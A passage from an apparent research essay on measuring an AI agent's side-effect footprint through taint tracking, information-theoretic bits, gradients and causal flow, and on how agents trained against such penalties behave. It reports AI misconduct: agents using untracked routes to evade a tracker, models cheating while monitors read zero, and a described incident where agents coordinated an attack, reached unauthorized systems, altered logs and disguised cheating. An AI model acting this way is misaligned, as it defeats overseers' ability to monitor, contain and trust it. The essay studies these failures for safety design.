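The pixelated and twisted pictures both look unrecognizable, but untwisting the second nearly restores the original. In another study, McCamant used taint tracking alone on voting software. The tracker marked up to 403 bits as derived from a barcode that holds only 132, mostly because the software sent the barcode twice and the tracker counted both copies.

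An observer learns nothing new from extra copies of a secret, so a measure of secrecy should ignore them. But a footprint measure that ignores copies doesn't show how far an effect has spread. Suppose the maintenance agent repairs the build script by inserting a 20-byte network address. All later effects of the edit pass through those 160 bits, so the total flow is at most 160 bits, whether the build copies the address into three files or three thousand.

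Measuring bits works better than counting marks for showing how much control the agent has over a single object. *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) used bits to sort a taint tracker's alarms. A tracker like TaintCheck raises an alarm when network data affects the address a program jumps to. A harmless program can trigger this alarm by using a byte from the network to choose among eight of its own routines. The sender then has 3 bits of influence, while an attacker who can supply any 32-bit address has 32. The researchers turned the program's instructions into a formula and used a solver to work out how many values the input could produce. On network servers, including those attacked by the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms, the measurement separated real attacks from false alarms. On the maintenance server, the same measurement could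 distinguish a file whose contents the agent can choose freely from one in which it can only switch a setting on or off.

### Taint with a size

Another way to grade taint is to replace each label with a gradient, the rate at which a value changes when the source changes. Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, give this example:

```
x1 := a * 8
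x2 := b / 8
y  := x1 + x2
```

A taint tracker marks y as derived from both a and b. The gradients are 8 for a and ⅛ for b, so a has 64 times as much influence.

Ordinary calculus doesn't apply to most program instructions, because they work on whole numbers and their results jump. Ryan and colleagues therefore try up to five nearby inputs and calculate the slope from one that changes the result without being too far away. They space these inputs according to the gradient of the previous instruction. Suppose a program multiplies its input by 4 and then takes the remainder after division by 4. The input to the second operation can only change by multiples of 4, so every trial gives 0 and the gradient is 0. A taint tracker would still mark the result, as it marks a value multiplied by zero.

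The researchers tested the method on seven programs that read files such as images and PDFs. To find the true influences, they changed each input byte in ten ways and watched the values on which the program branched. The average results over the seven programs were:

| Method | Share of reported influences that were real | Share of real influences found |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary taint tracker | 39% | 86% |
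| Gradients | 69% | 76% |

Compared with the taint tracker, the gradient method raised the F1 score by about 20 points on average and slowed the program by only about 3%. It also scored 22% higher than Flowcheck on average. When tested on two known security flaws, the taint tracker marked so much data that it ran out of labels and crashed, while the gradient method found both flaws.

Finding a lower share of real influences is a disadvantage when measuring a footprint, and the test understated the problem. The researchers left out runs in which a changed input sent the program down a different path, because neither method follows implicit flows. When a trial input would change a branch, the tool sets the gradient to zero. In the earlier example of a backup job that runs whenever a setting is at least 20, an agent that raises the setting from 10 to 50 would get a gradient of zero for every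 file the job writes.

Unlike bit counts, gradients can be large when a small cause has a large effect. Ryan and colleagues found a program in which the gradient of the amount of memory requested with respect to a single input byte was one million. But a gradient's size depends on the units. This one would be a thousand times smaller if the program counted memory in kilobytes, so a designer can't add up gradients for memory, temperature and money without deciding what each is worth. Gradients also grow at every step in a chaotic system. If small differences double each hour, the gradient exceeds one billion after 30 hours, whether the action was careful or careless.

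### Correlation and intervention

Leakage measures how well the agent's action can be predicted from the state of the world, and the prediction can be accurate even if the agent caused nothing. In the earlier example, an alert prompts both an edit and an email, so someone who sees the email can infer that the agent probably made the edit, even though the edit didn't cause the email.

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure, causal information flow, that avoids this by setting the action by hand, as in Pearl's theory. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, state it as the average of this quantity:

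log₂ [ p(b | set a, set s) ÷ Σ p(a′ | set s) × p(b | set a′, set s) ]

Here a is the action, b is the later state of some object, and s is the state of the object's other causes, which the analyst also sets. The sum runs over all possible actions a′. The numerator is the probability of b after action a, and the denominator is the average probability of b over every action the agent might have taken. For the email the two are equal, so the flow is zero.

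Lizier and Prokopenko compared causal flow with transfer entropy, which measures how much a source helps predict an object's next state when the object's past is already known. In Rule 54, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, the causal flow from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits per step, but the transfer entropy was only 0.080. Much of the difference came from regions that repeat every four steps. There, a cell's past already predicts its future, so its left-hand neighbour adds no information, although changing that neighbour would still change the cell.

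An agent with a routine would produce the same gap. Suppose it empties a folder every second night, and users refill the folder each day. After a few days anyone can predict the folder's state from its past, so the transfer entropy is zero, while the causal flow is 1 bit. But causal flow is an average weighted by how often the agent takes each action. If the agent empties the folder every night, the average includes only that action, and the causal flow is also zero.

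When an agent acts over many steps, influence runs both ways, because the agent responds to what it observes. Directed information separates the two directions. For actions X₁ to Xₙ and states Y₁ to Yₙ, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, define it as:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far add to a prediction of the current state, beyond what earlier states provide. The total information that the actions and states share is the directed information from the agent to the world plus the information from the world's past to the agent. Suppose a server's load is randomly high or low each day, and for 30 days the agent reports the previous day's load. Its reports and the loads share 29 bits, all of which flow from the server to the agent, so the agent's footprint is zero.

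Directed information is still calculated from observations, so it matches the result of an intervention only if no hidden cause affects both sequences. If an unrecorded schedule triggers the agent and then changes the server an hour later, the agent appears to have changed the server. Raginsky showed how to use conditional directed information to test whether a set of recorded variables is enough to rule out such hidden causes.

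Estimating it from data is also hard. For the simplest estimator, Tsur and colleagues cite an error bound that grows with kᵐ, where k is the number of possible symbols and m is twice the number of past steps that matter, plus one. With ten symbols and three past steps, this factor is ten million.

### A switch and a clerk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raises an objection that applies to all of these bit counts. The paper discusses a penalty on empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to the later state of the world. Other researchers have rewarded agents for gaining empowerment, since it gives them more control over their surroundings.

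Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off power to a million homes. It has two options, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. A clerk writes down everything another agent does. The notes reveal each action completely, so that agent's empowerment is as high as it can be, although the notes may harm nobody. If it makes 1,000 moves with eight options each, the notes contain 3,000 bits. With a penalty of 0.01 points per bit, the recorded agent would lose 30 points and the agent with the button would lose at most 0.01.

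Amodei and colleagues added that a penalty on empowerment can reward destruction. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer choose whether to break it, so it has fewer options and a lower penalty.

Counting marks gives a more sensible answer for the switch. If a simulator calculates each home's supply from the switch's position, the mark reaches a million homes, while the clerk's notebook is a single marked object. Bits measure how many outcomes the agent can choose among, but the harm depends on what those outcomes are.

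### Weighting bits by what is at stake

One reply is to give more weight to bits that matter more. Scaling up the gain function in g-leakage does not do this, because g-leakage is a ratio. If every correct guess about the switch is worth a million points instead of one, the expected gain rises by the same factor with and without the record, and the leakage is still 1 bit.

No other choice of stakes can raise g-leakage above 1 bit when there are two possible observations, as long as gains are never negative. Each observation can contribute at most the gain the observer expected beforehand, so two can at most double the expected gain.

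Subtracting the two gains instead of dividing them removes this limit. If the agent presses the button half the time, the observer's expected gain rises from 500,000 to 1,000,000, and the difference reflects the stakes. But the designer chose the figure of one million. The designer has to judge what every object is worth in the same way, and will miss anything nobody thought to value. The gain also goes to an observer who is trying to guess what the agent did, and that observer may not be the person whose lights went out.

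### Adding up bits object by object

Another reply is to measure the leakage to each object separately and add the results. In the table, the agent with the button presses it half the time, and the clerk's notebook counts as one object.

| Basis of the penalty | Power switch | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Bits revealed by the world as a whole | 1 | 3,000 |
| Bits added up over objects | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
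| Marked objects | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The sum ranks the two cases correctly without requiring a judgment of how much each effect matters. On the maintenance server, if the agent is equally likely to repair the script or do nothing, each of the five files that depend on the repair carries 1 bit of information about which it did. The sum is 5 bits, which matches the five files found by comparison with inaction.

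The designer's choice of objects brings value judgments back into the measure. If the designer treats the power grid as one object, the switch again counts as 1 bit. A million lamps that flicker for a moment count as much as a million homes without power. The sum can also miss an effect that appears only when someone combines two objects. If the agent writes a random string to one file and the exclusive-or of that string and a message to another, someone needs both files to learn anything about the message, and can then recover all of it.

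In a chaotic system, the sum of bits depends on what the analyst treats as known. If the rest of the weather is uncertain, each later weather variable carries almost no information about a butterfly's flap, so the sum stays near zero and the penalty does not saturate as taint marks do. If the analyst fixes the rest of the weather exactly, as causal information flow can require, nearly every later variable depends on the flap, and the sum saturates just as taint marks do.

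Treating the weather as uncertain can seriously understate the agent's influence when the agent knows more than the analyst. Suppose the air is in a certain state half the time, and a tornado forms if either the air is in that state or the agent flaps, but not both. An analyst who can't see the air puts the chance of a tornado at one half whether or not the agent flaps, and so calculates a causal flow of zero. The result is the same even if the agent can see the air and produce a tornado every time by choosing when to flap.

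### Using bits as a limit

Instead of including bits in the penalty, a designer could cap how many may pass from the agent to the world. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES similarly limit what passes to an agent. McCamant describes a check that could enforce such a cap, using about twice the normal computation. Two copies of a program run side by side, one with the real secret and one with a harmless substitute. At an approved point, the real copy passes a few bits to the other. If both then produce the same output, nothing else about the secret affected that output. When the check is applied to an agent's footprint, the secret would be the agent's output, and the approved bits would be the agent's permitted choice.

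With a limit of k bits, the agent can choose among at most 2ᵏ outcomes. Nobody has to assign a value to each outcome, but someone has to confirm that all of them are acceptable. A single bit allows two outcomes, and an engineer who examined both positions of the power switch would refuse to connect it to the agent. One bit a day for 20 days allows 1,048,576 sequences, too many to examine by hand. McCamant notes that, for secrets, measuring bits is similarly useful only if the permitted flows are smaller than the harmful ones. The power switch fails this condition because the harmful choice takes only one bit, and no choice is smaller than that.

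In a chaotic system, the engineer can't examine even two outcomes, because nobody can predict the weather a month ahead, with or without the flap of a butterfly's wings. An agent with better forecasts could stay within a one-bit limit and still decide whether a tornado forms.

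## What does an agent do when it is optimized against the penalty?

A tracker can be accurate for ordinary programs and still fail once designers reward an agent for a low count. Suppose there are 100 ways to do a task, and the tracker misses the effects of one of them. If programs choose among the 100 for reasons unrelated to the tracker, it works 99% of the time. But an agent trained to maximize reward may settle on the way the tracker misses, and the tracker would then fail every time.

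Security researchers have found that the accuracy a tracker needs depends on who wrote the code. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) found that simple taint analysis was sufficient for most of the security problems they studied in JavaScript programs. They found no evidence that tracking hidden implicit flows, which come from branches a program did not take, would have revealed more. The programmers had made mistakes but were not trying to get past a tracker. *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) distinguishes such code from code written by an attacker. Implicit flows are often harmless in ordinary code, but an attacker can exploit them in malicious code, so a tracker has to follow them there. A tracker for an agent trained on a footprint penalty should meet this stricter standard even if the agent has no intention of deceiving anyone, because training favours whatever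 lowers the penalty.

### When the agent changes route

Suppose the repair to the build script is now worth 5 points, and the agent can make it in two ways that have identical effects on the server. The tracker marks 62 files if the agent takes the tracked route and none if it takes the untracked route, but the untracked route is slower and reduces the agent's score by 2 points.

tracked route: 5 − 62λ

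untracked route: 5 − 2 = 3

The untracked route earns more when 62λ is greater than 2, which means when λ exceeds 2/62, or about 0.032.

| λ | Tracked route | Untracked route | Agent's choice | Marks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.38 | 3 | tracked | 62 |
| 0.03 | 3.14 | 3 | tracked | 62 |
| 0.04 | 2.52 | 3 | untracked | 0 |
| 0.10 | −1.20 | 3 | untracked | 0 |

The agent changes the server by the same amount in every row, even though raising λ from 0.03 to 0.04 reduces the measured footprint from 62 to zero.

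This also undermines Krakovna's advice to start with a very high λ and then lower it. The agent would stay idle until λ fell below about 0.081 if only the tracked route were available, but with both routes available it makes the repair at any λ and the count is zero. A designer following the advice would conclude that the first setting was ideal.

The agent has no reason to evade the tracker if evasion loses more points than the task earns. When the repair earns only 1 point, as in earlier examples, the untracked route leaves the agent with a net loss of 1 point, so the agent never takes it. A designer could cap the reward for each task below the fewest points an agent could lose by taking an untracked route, but would have to know that number, and it may fall as agents become more capable.

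The tracker doesn't have to be perfect either. If it marks at least 38 of the 62 files on the second route, the agent never takes that route. By the time λ is high enough to make the second route better than the first, both lose points and the agent does nothing. If a task is worth R points and evasion loses the agent c points, the share of marks the tracker has to catch is (R − c)/R. This share rises with the value of the task. When evasion loses 2 points, it is 60% for a task worth 5 points, 90% for one worth 20 and 96% for one worth 50.

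### No special kind of variance

Arbital's *Safe impact measure* sets a standard that rules out untracked routes. The measure has to capture so much that no strategy, however clever, can produce "some special type of variance that evades the measure". Ideally it would pass the article's Omni Test, meaning that even an agent that suddenly controlled every particle in the universe could not greatly influence the future without scoring a high impact. The measure also must not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact. A taint count has trouble meeting both conditions, because each channel a designer adds to satisfy the first produces more marks and makes the second harder to satisfy.

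The article's reason for optimism is that a simple quantity might serve as an upper limit on a complicated one. A measure of the impact on everything would include the impact on whatever people care about, without anyone having to list those things. A taint count doesn't provide such a limit, because an agent that cancels a backup can have a large impact while leaving a single mark.

*Low impact* explains, under the heading "nearest unblocked neighbor", that if the best plan has a high impact, the best plan under an imperfect penalty may be a similar one whose impact the measure misses. The more a perfect measure would have restricted the agent, the more the agent gains from a gap in an imperfect one. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, this can happen even if the agent doesn't reason about consequences. It can happen in any search that, when blocked from one solution, can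 find a neighbouring one that meets the same criterion. Training by trial and error is a search of this kind.

Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* opens by quoting the requirement. The paper introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner proved that, for an idealized agent, any action that changes its ability to pursue its own goal also changes its ability to pursue at least one other, and he concluded that the agent could not get around the penalty. This method avoids the problem of listing channels, but it calculates the penalty from the agent's own predictions, so unlike a taint count, it requires a world model.

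### Where a tracker has gaps

Different gaps in a taint tracker would need different fixes. Some exist because the designer chose not to track certain flows. Others involve the machine's physical behaviour, other agents and people, or processes that nobody can predict.

| Kind of gap | Why the marks stop | What closing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Flows ignored by design, such as branches not taken | The designer left them out to limit false marks | Source code, or a second run for comparison |
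| Timing and other physical behaviour | No stored value carries the influence | Control over everything the programs share |
| Other agents and people | The tracker can't see how they reach decisions | A rule for assigning their actions to the agent |
| Chaotic processes | The process lies outside the tracked system, or its effects are too small to follow | A way to distinguish deliberate from accidental effects |

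Computer security researchers have worried about the second kind since Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels use files and other memory. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the computer's load.

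An agent can unintentionally affect other programs through the same load. If it runs a demanding job, a monitoring program may time out waiting for a reply and skip its nightly report. The agent's job caused the omission, even though no marked data reached the monitor.

The designer must choose between a penalty that encourages the agent to work through other agents and people and one that encourages it to restrict them. In a group of agents, one agent may also send another a message by a route the tracker doesn't cover, and everything the second agent does after that appears to originate with the second agent.

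Chaotic processes inside the tracker's boundary spread the marks to everything, while the tracker records nothing about those outside it. In an online discussion of impact measures, Krakovna pointed out that people can't use butterfly effects because they can't foresee them, whereas AI systems might cause them on purpose. If the penalty left such effects out, an agent would gain by acting through them. She saw two ways to stop butterfly effects from overwhelming a penalty: treat them as part of the baseline, or measure impact with a world model too weak to predict them. Both exempt the effects and so create the incentive she warned about. Another participant proposed examining an agent's internal workings to see whether it was deliberately aiming at some part of the world, but thought this might first require several advances in philosophy.

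### Evidence from trained models

The nearest evidence comes from language models trained against other kinds of monitor. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized a model for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor's median reading ended at zero in all six runs, while the share of answers in which the model cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. Both monitors used in those runs had passed an accuracy test on a fixed set of earlier answers, but with only moderate scores of 0.75 and 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

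In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model trained against a monitor cheated less for about 400 training steps, then went back to cheating in ways the monitor did not detect. A short trial of a footprint penalty could therefore end while the penalty still appeared to work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general pattern in which behaviour reorganizes around whatever part of the goal the evaluation measures.

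Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In the information-theory experiments, an additional reward for keeping the model's written reasoning closely connected to its output kept the monitor accurate in all three environments. Zhou and Tao also mention earlier work in which models became honest when the penalty was stronger and training kept them closer to their original behaviour. That work qualifies the route-switching calculation, which assumes that using the untracked route always takes 2 points off the agent's reward. If the original model rarely uses that route, training that keeps the agent close to its original behaviour would take off more. If it took off 5 points, the untracked route would earn nothing, and a high λ would once again make the agent stop.

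A low reading can also come from a fault in the monitor. In three further runs, Zhou and Tao's third monitor read almost zero from the first recorded step, because they had tested it at one position in the model's output and then used it at another. All three runs ended in heavy cheating. A designer who measures a footprint of zero likewise needs to test the measure on a case where they know what the agent changed.

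Agents have also found ways to influence one another that their developers did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through an unauthorized shared message board. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, although they were supposed to be isolated in separate test environments.

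### Marking whatever the tracker can't follow

The most cautious defence is to assume that anything the agent could have influenced through an untracked channel carries the agent's mark. If the second route to the repair then counts for at least 62 marks, the agent has no reason to give up 2 points to take it. This defence works for any channel the designer has thought of, even if nobody can tell whether the agent used that channel.

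Tracking extra channels has the drawback of producing more marks. Suppose the designer marks everything written by programs that share a processor with the agent, and these programs write 500 files overnight. At λ = 0.01 per marked file, the agent loses 5 points each night just for being switched on, however carefully it acts. Extra channels also let each mark spread to more objects, so saturation happens sooner.

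A designer could limit the cautious rule to the untracked routes that are easiest for the agent to use, since the tracker only has to catch enough of the marks. But in King and colleagues' tests of implicit flows, most alarms were false even on a few short security functions. The designer would also need to know which routes are easiest for the agent, and these may differ from the ones that look easy to a person.

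### Closing the environment

Designers can also reduce the number of channels instead of tracking more of them. Lampson's first rule was total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. This would certainly work, but he considered it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. His weaker rule lets the program call others if they are trusted or also confined. For an agent, this rule would put every untrusted program it can start inside the same closed environment.

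Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry. Such a limit would not stop the agent with the power switch, because that agent needs only one bit.

*Safe impact measure* describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal to combine a closed environment with an impact penalty. An AI system that only answers questions sits in a sealed box with one output channel. There is a small chance that random noise supplies the output instead of the system. The penalty compares the world after the system's message with a world in which the noise happened to produce the same message. The message's own effects cancel out, so the system loses reward only for affecting the world in some other way. The comparison again requires a model of both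 worlds.

The 2026 incident shows how hard it is to keep an environment closed. OpenAI stated that its models communicated through unauthorized channels, gained internet access and reached other companies' systems. Greenblatt noted that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack. The models ran with reduced safeguards, so stricter isolation might have held. Still, the agents shared infrastructure, so putting them in separate environments did not isolate them.

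Isolation also limits what an agent can do. A maintenance agent in a sealed copy of the server can repair only the copy. Someone has to review the repair and install it on the real server. The repair's effects are then outside the closed environment.

### Keeping the tracker out of reach

The tracker also has to run somewhere the agent can't modify, and the 2026 incident provides some evidence that this protection works. Agents altered the action logs they could reach, but the transcripts that investigators read did not come from those logs. Greenblatt and the other investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original record in the week they examined.

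A protected record can still contain false information. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a tool's recorded output misleading, although the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice. A footprint tracker should therefore observe what programs do through the operating system rather than rely on what the agent's tools report. Even a tracker that agents can't alter has all the gaps in the table above.

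### Auditing instead of training

The last defence is to keep the footprint out of the reward and use it only to check the finished agent. Matt MacDermott gave a numerical argument for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned AI, meaning one that does what people intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.

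If the developer never trains on the test and discards every AI that fails, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, and small changes are enough for a misaligned AI to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. MacDermott derived the 50% figure from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a judgment about the effects of training.

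To apply this to a footprint, the developer would train several agents on the task alone, run each on a copy of the server and reject those with large marked sets. On MacDermott's numbers, only 18 in 100 would pass, so the developer would train five or six agents for each one kept. An audit doesn't teach an agent to be careful, so if hardly any agents become careful without a penalty, there may be few worth selecting. MacDermott accepted a similar objection: if 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass a test, an AI that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that training methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less.

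Repeated audits can bring the original problem back if developers use the results to decide what to try next, because they are then also searching for agents with low counts, though much more slowly than training does. MacDermott thought overfitting to a test used this way was possible but much less of a problem in practice.

Others have argued against keeping every measure out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that measures are much more useful for evaluation if developers don't train on them, but points out that all alignment training relies on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. A few results suggest that training on measures may be safe when they are strong and varied enough. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise recommends using some measures in training and holding others in reserve.

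A designer could divide the work this way by training on the taint count and auditing with a second run of the server without the agent. In the route-switching example, the count would be zero, but the second run would reveal every file that differed. Zhou and Tao similarly concluded that a monitor used in training needs a separate check on behaviour. The second run still misses some things, such as people's reactions and repairs that a backup would have made. If the designer penalized disagreement between the two measures, the second would also become a training signal.

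An agent also has an incentive to hide its footprint if it knows or suspects that an audit will fail it for a high count, even when the count isn't part of its reward. According to Greenblatt, agents in the 2026 incident believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers they had clearly obtained by cheating. They were wrong, but they put days of work into making their cheating look legitimate.

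Audits of large groups of agents are also expensive. A comment under the LessWrong version of the METR report cites METR's estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of language-model computation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) recounts that the investigators didn't have time to read the records by hand, so they relied on one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A taint log could narrow such a search without relying on a model's judgment, because ordinary software can list the files and messages that descend from a chosen agent's actions. Investigators would still need other ways to find anything that travelled through an untracked channel.
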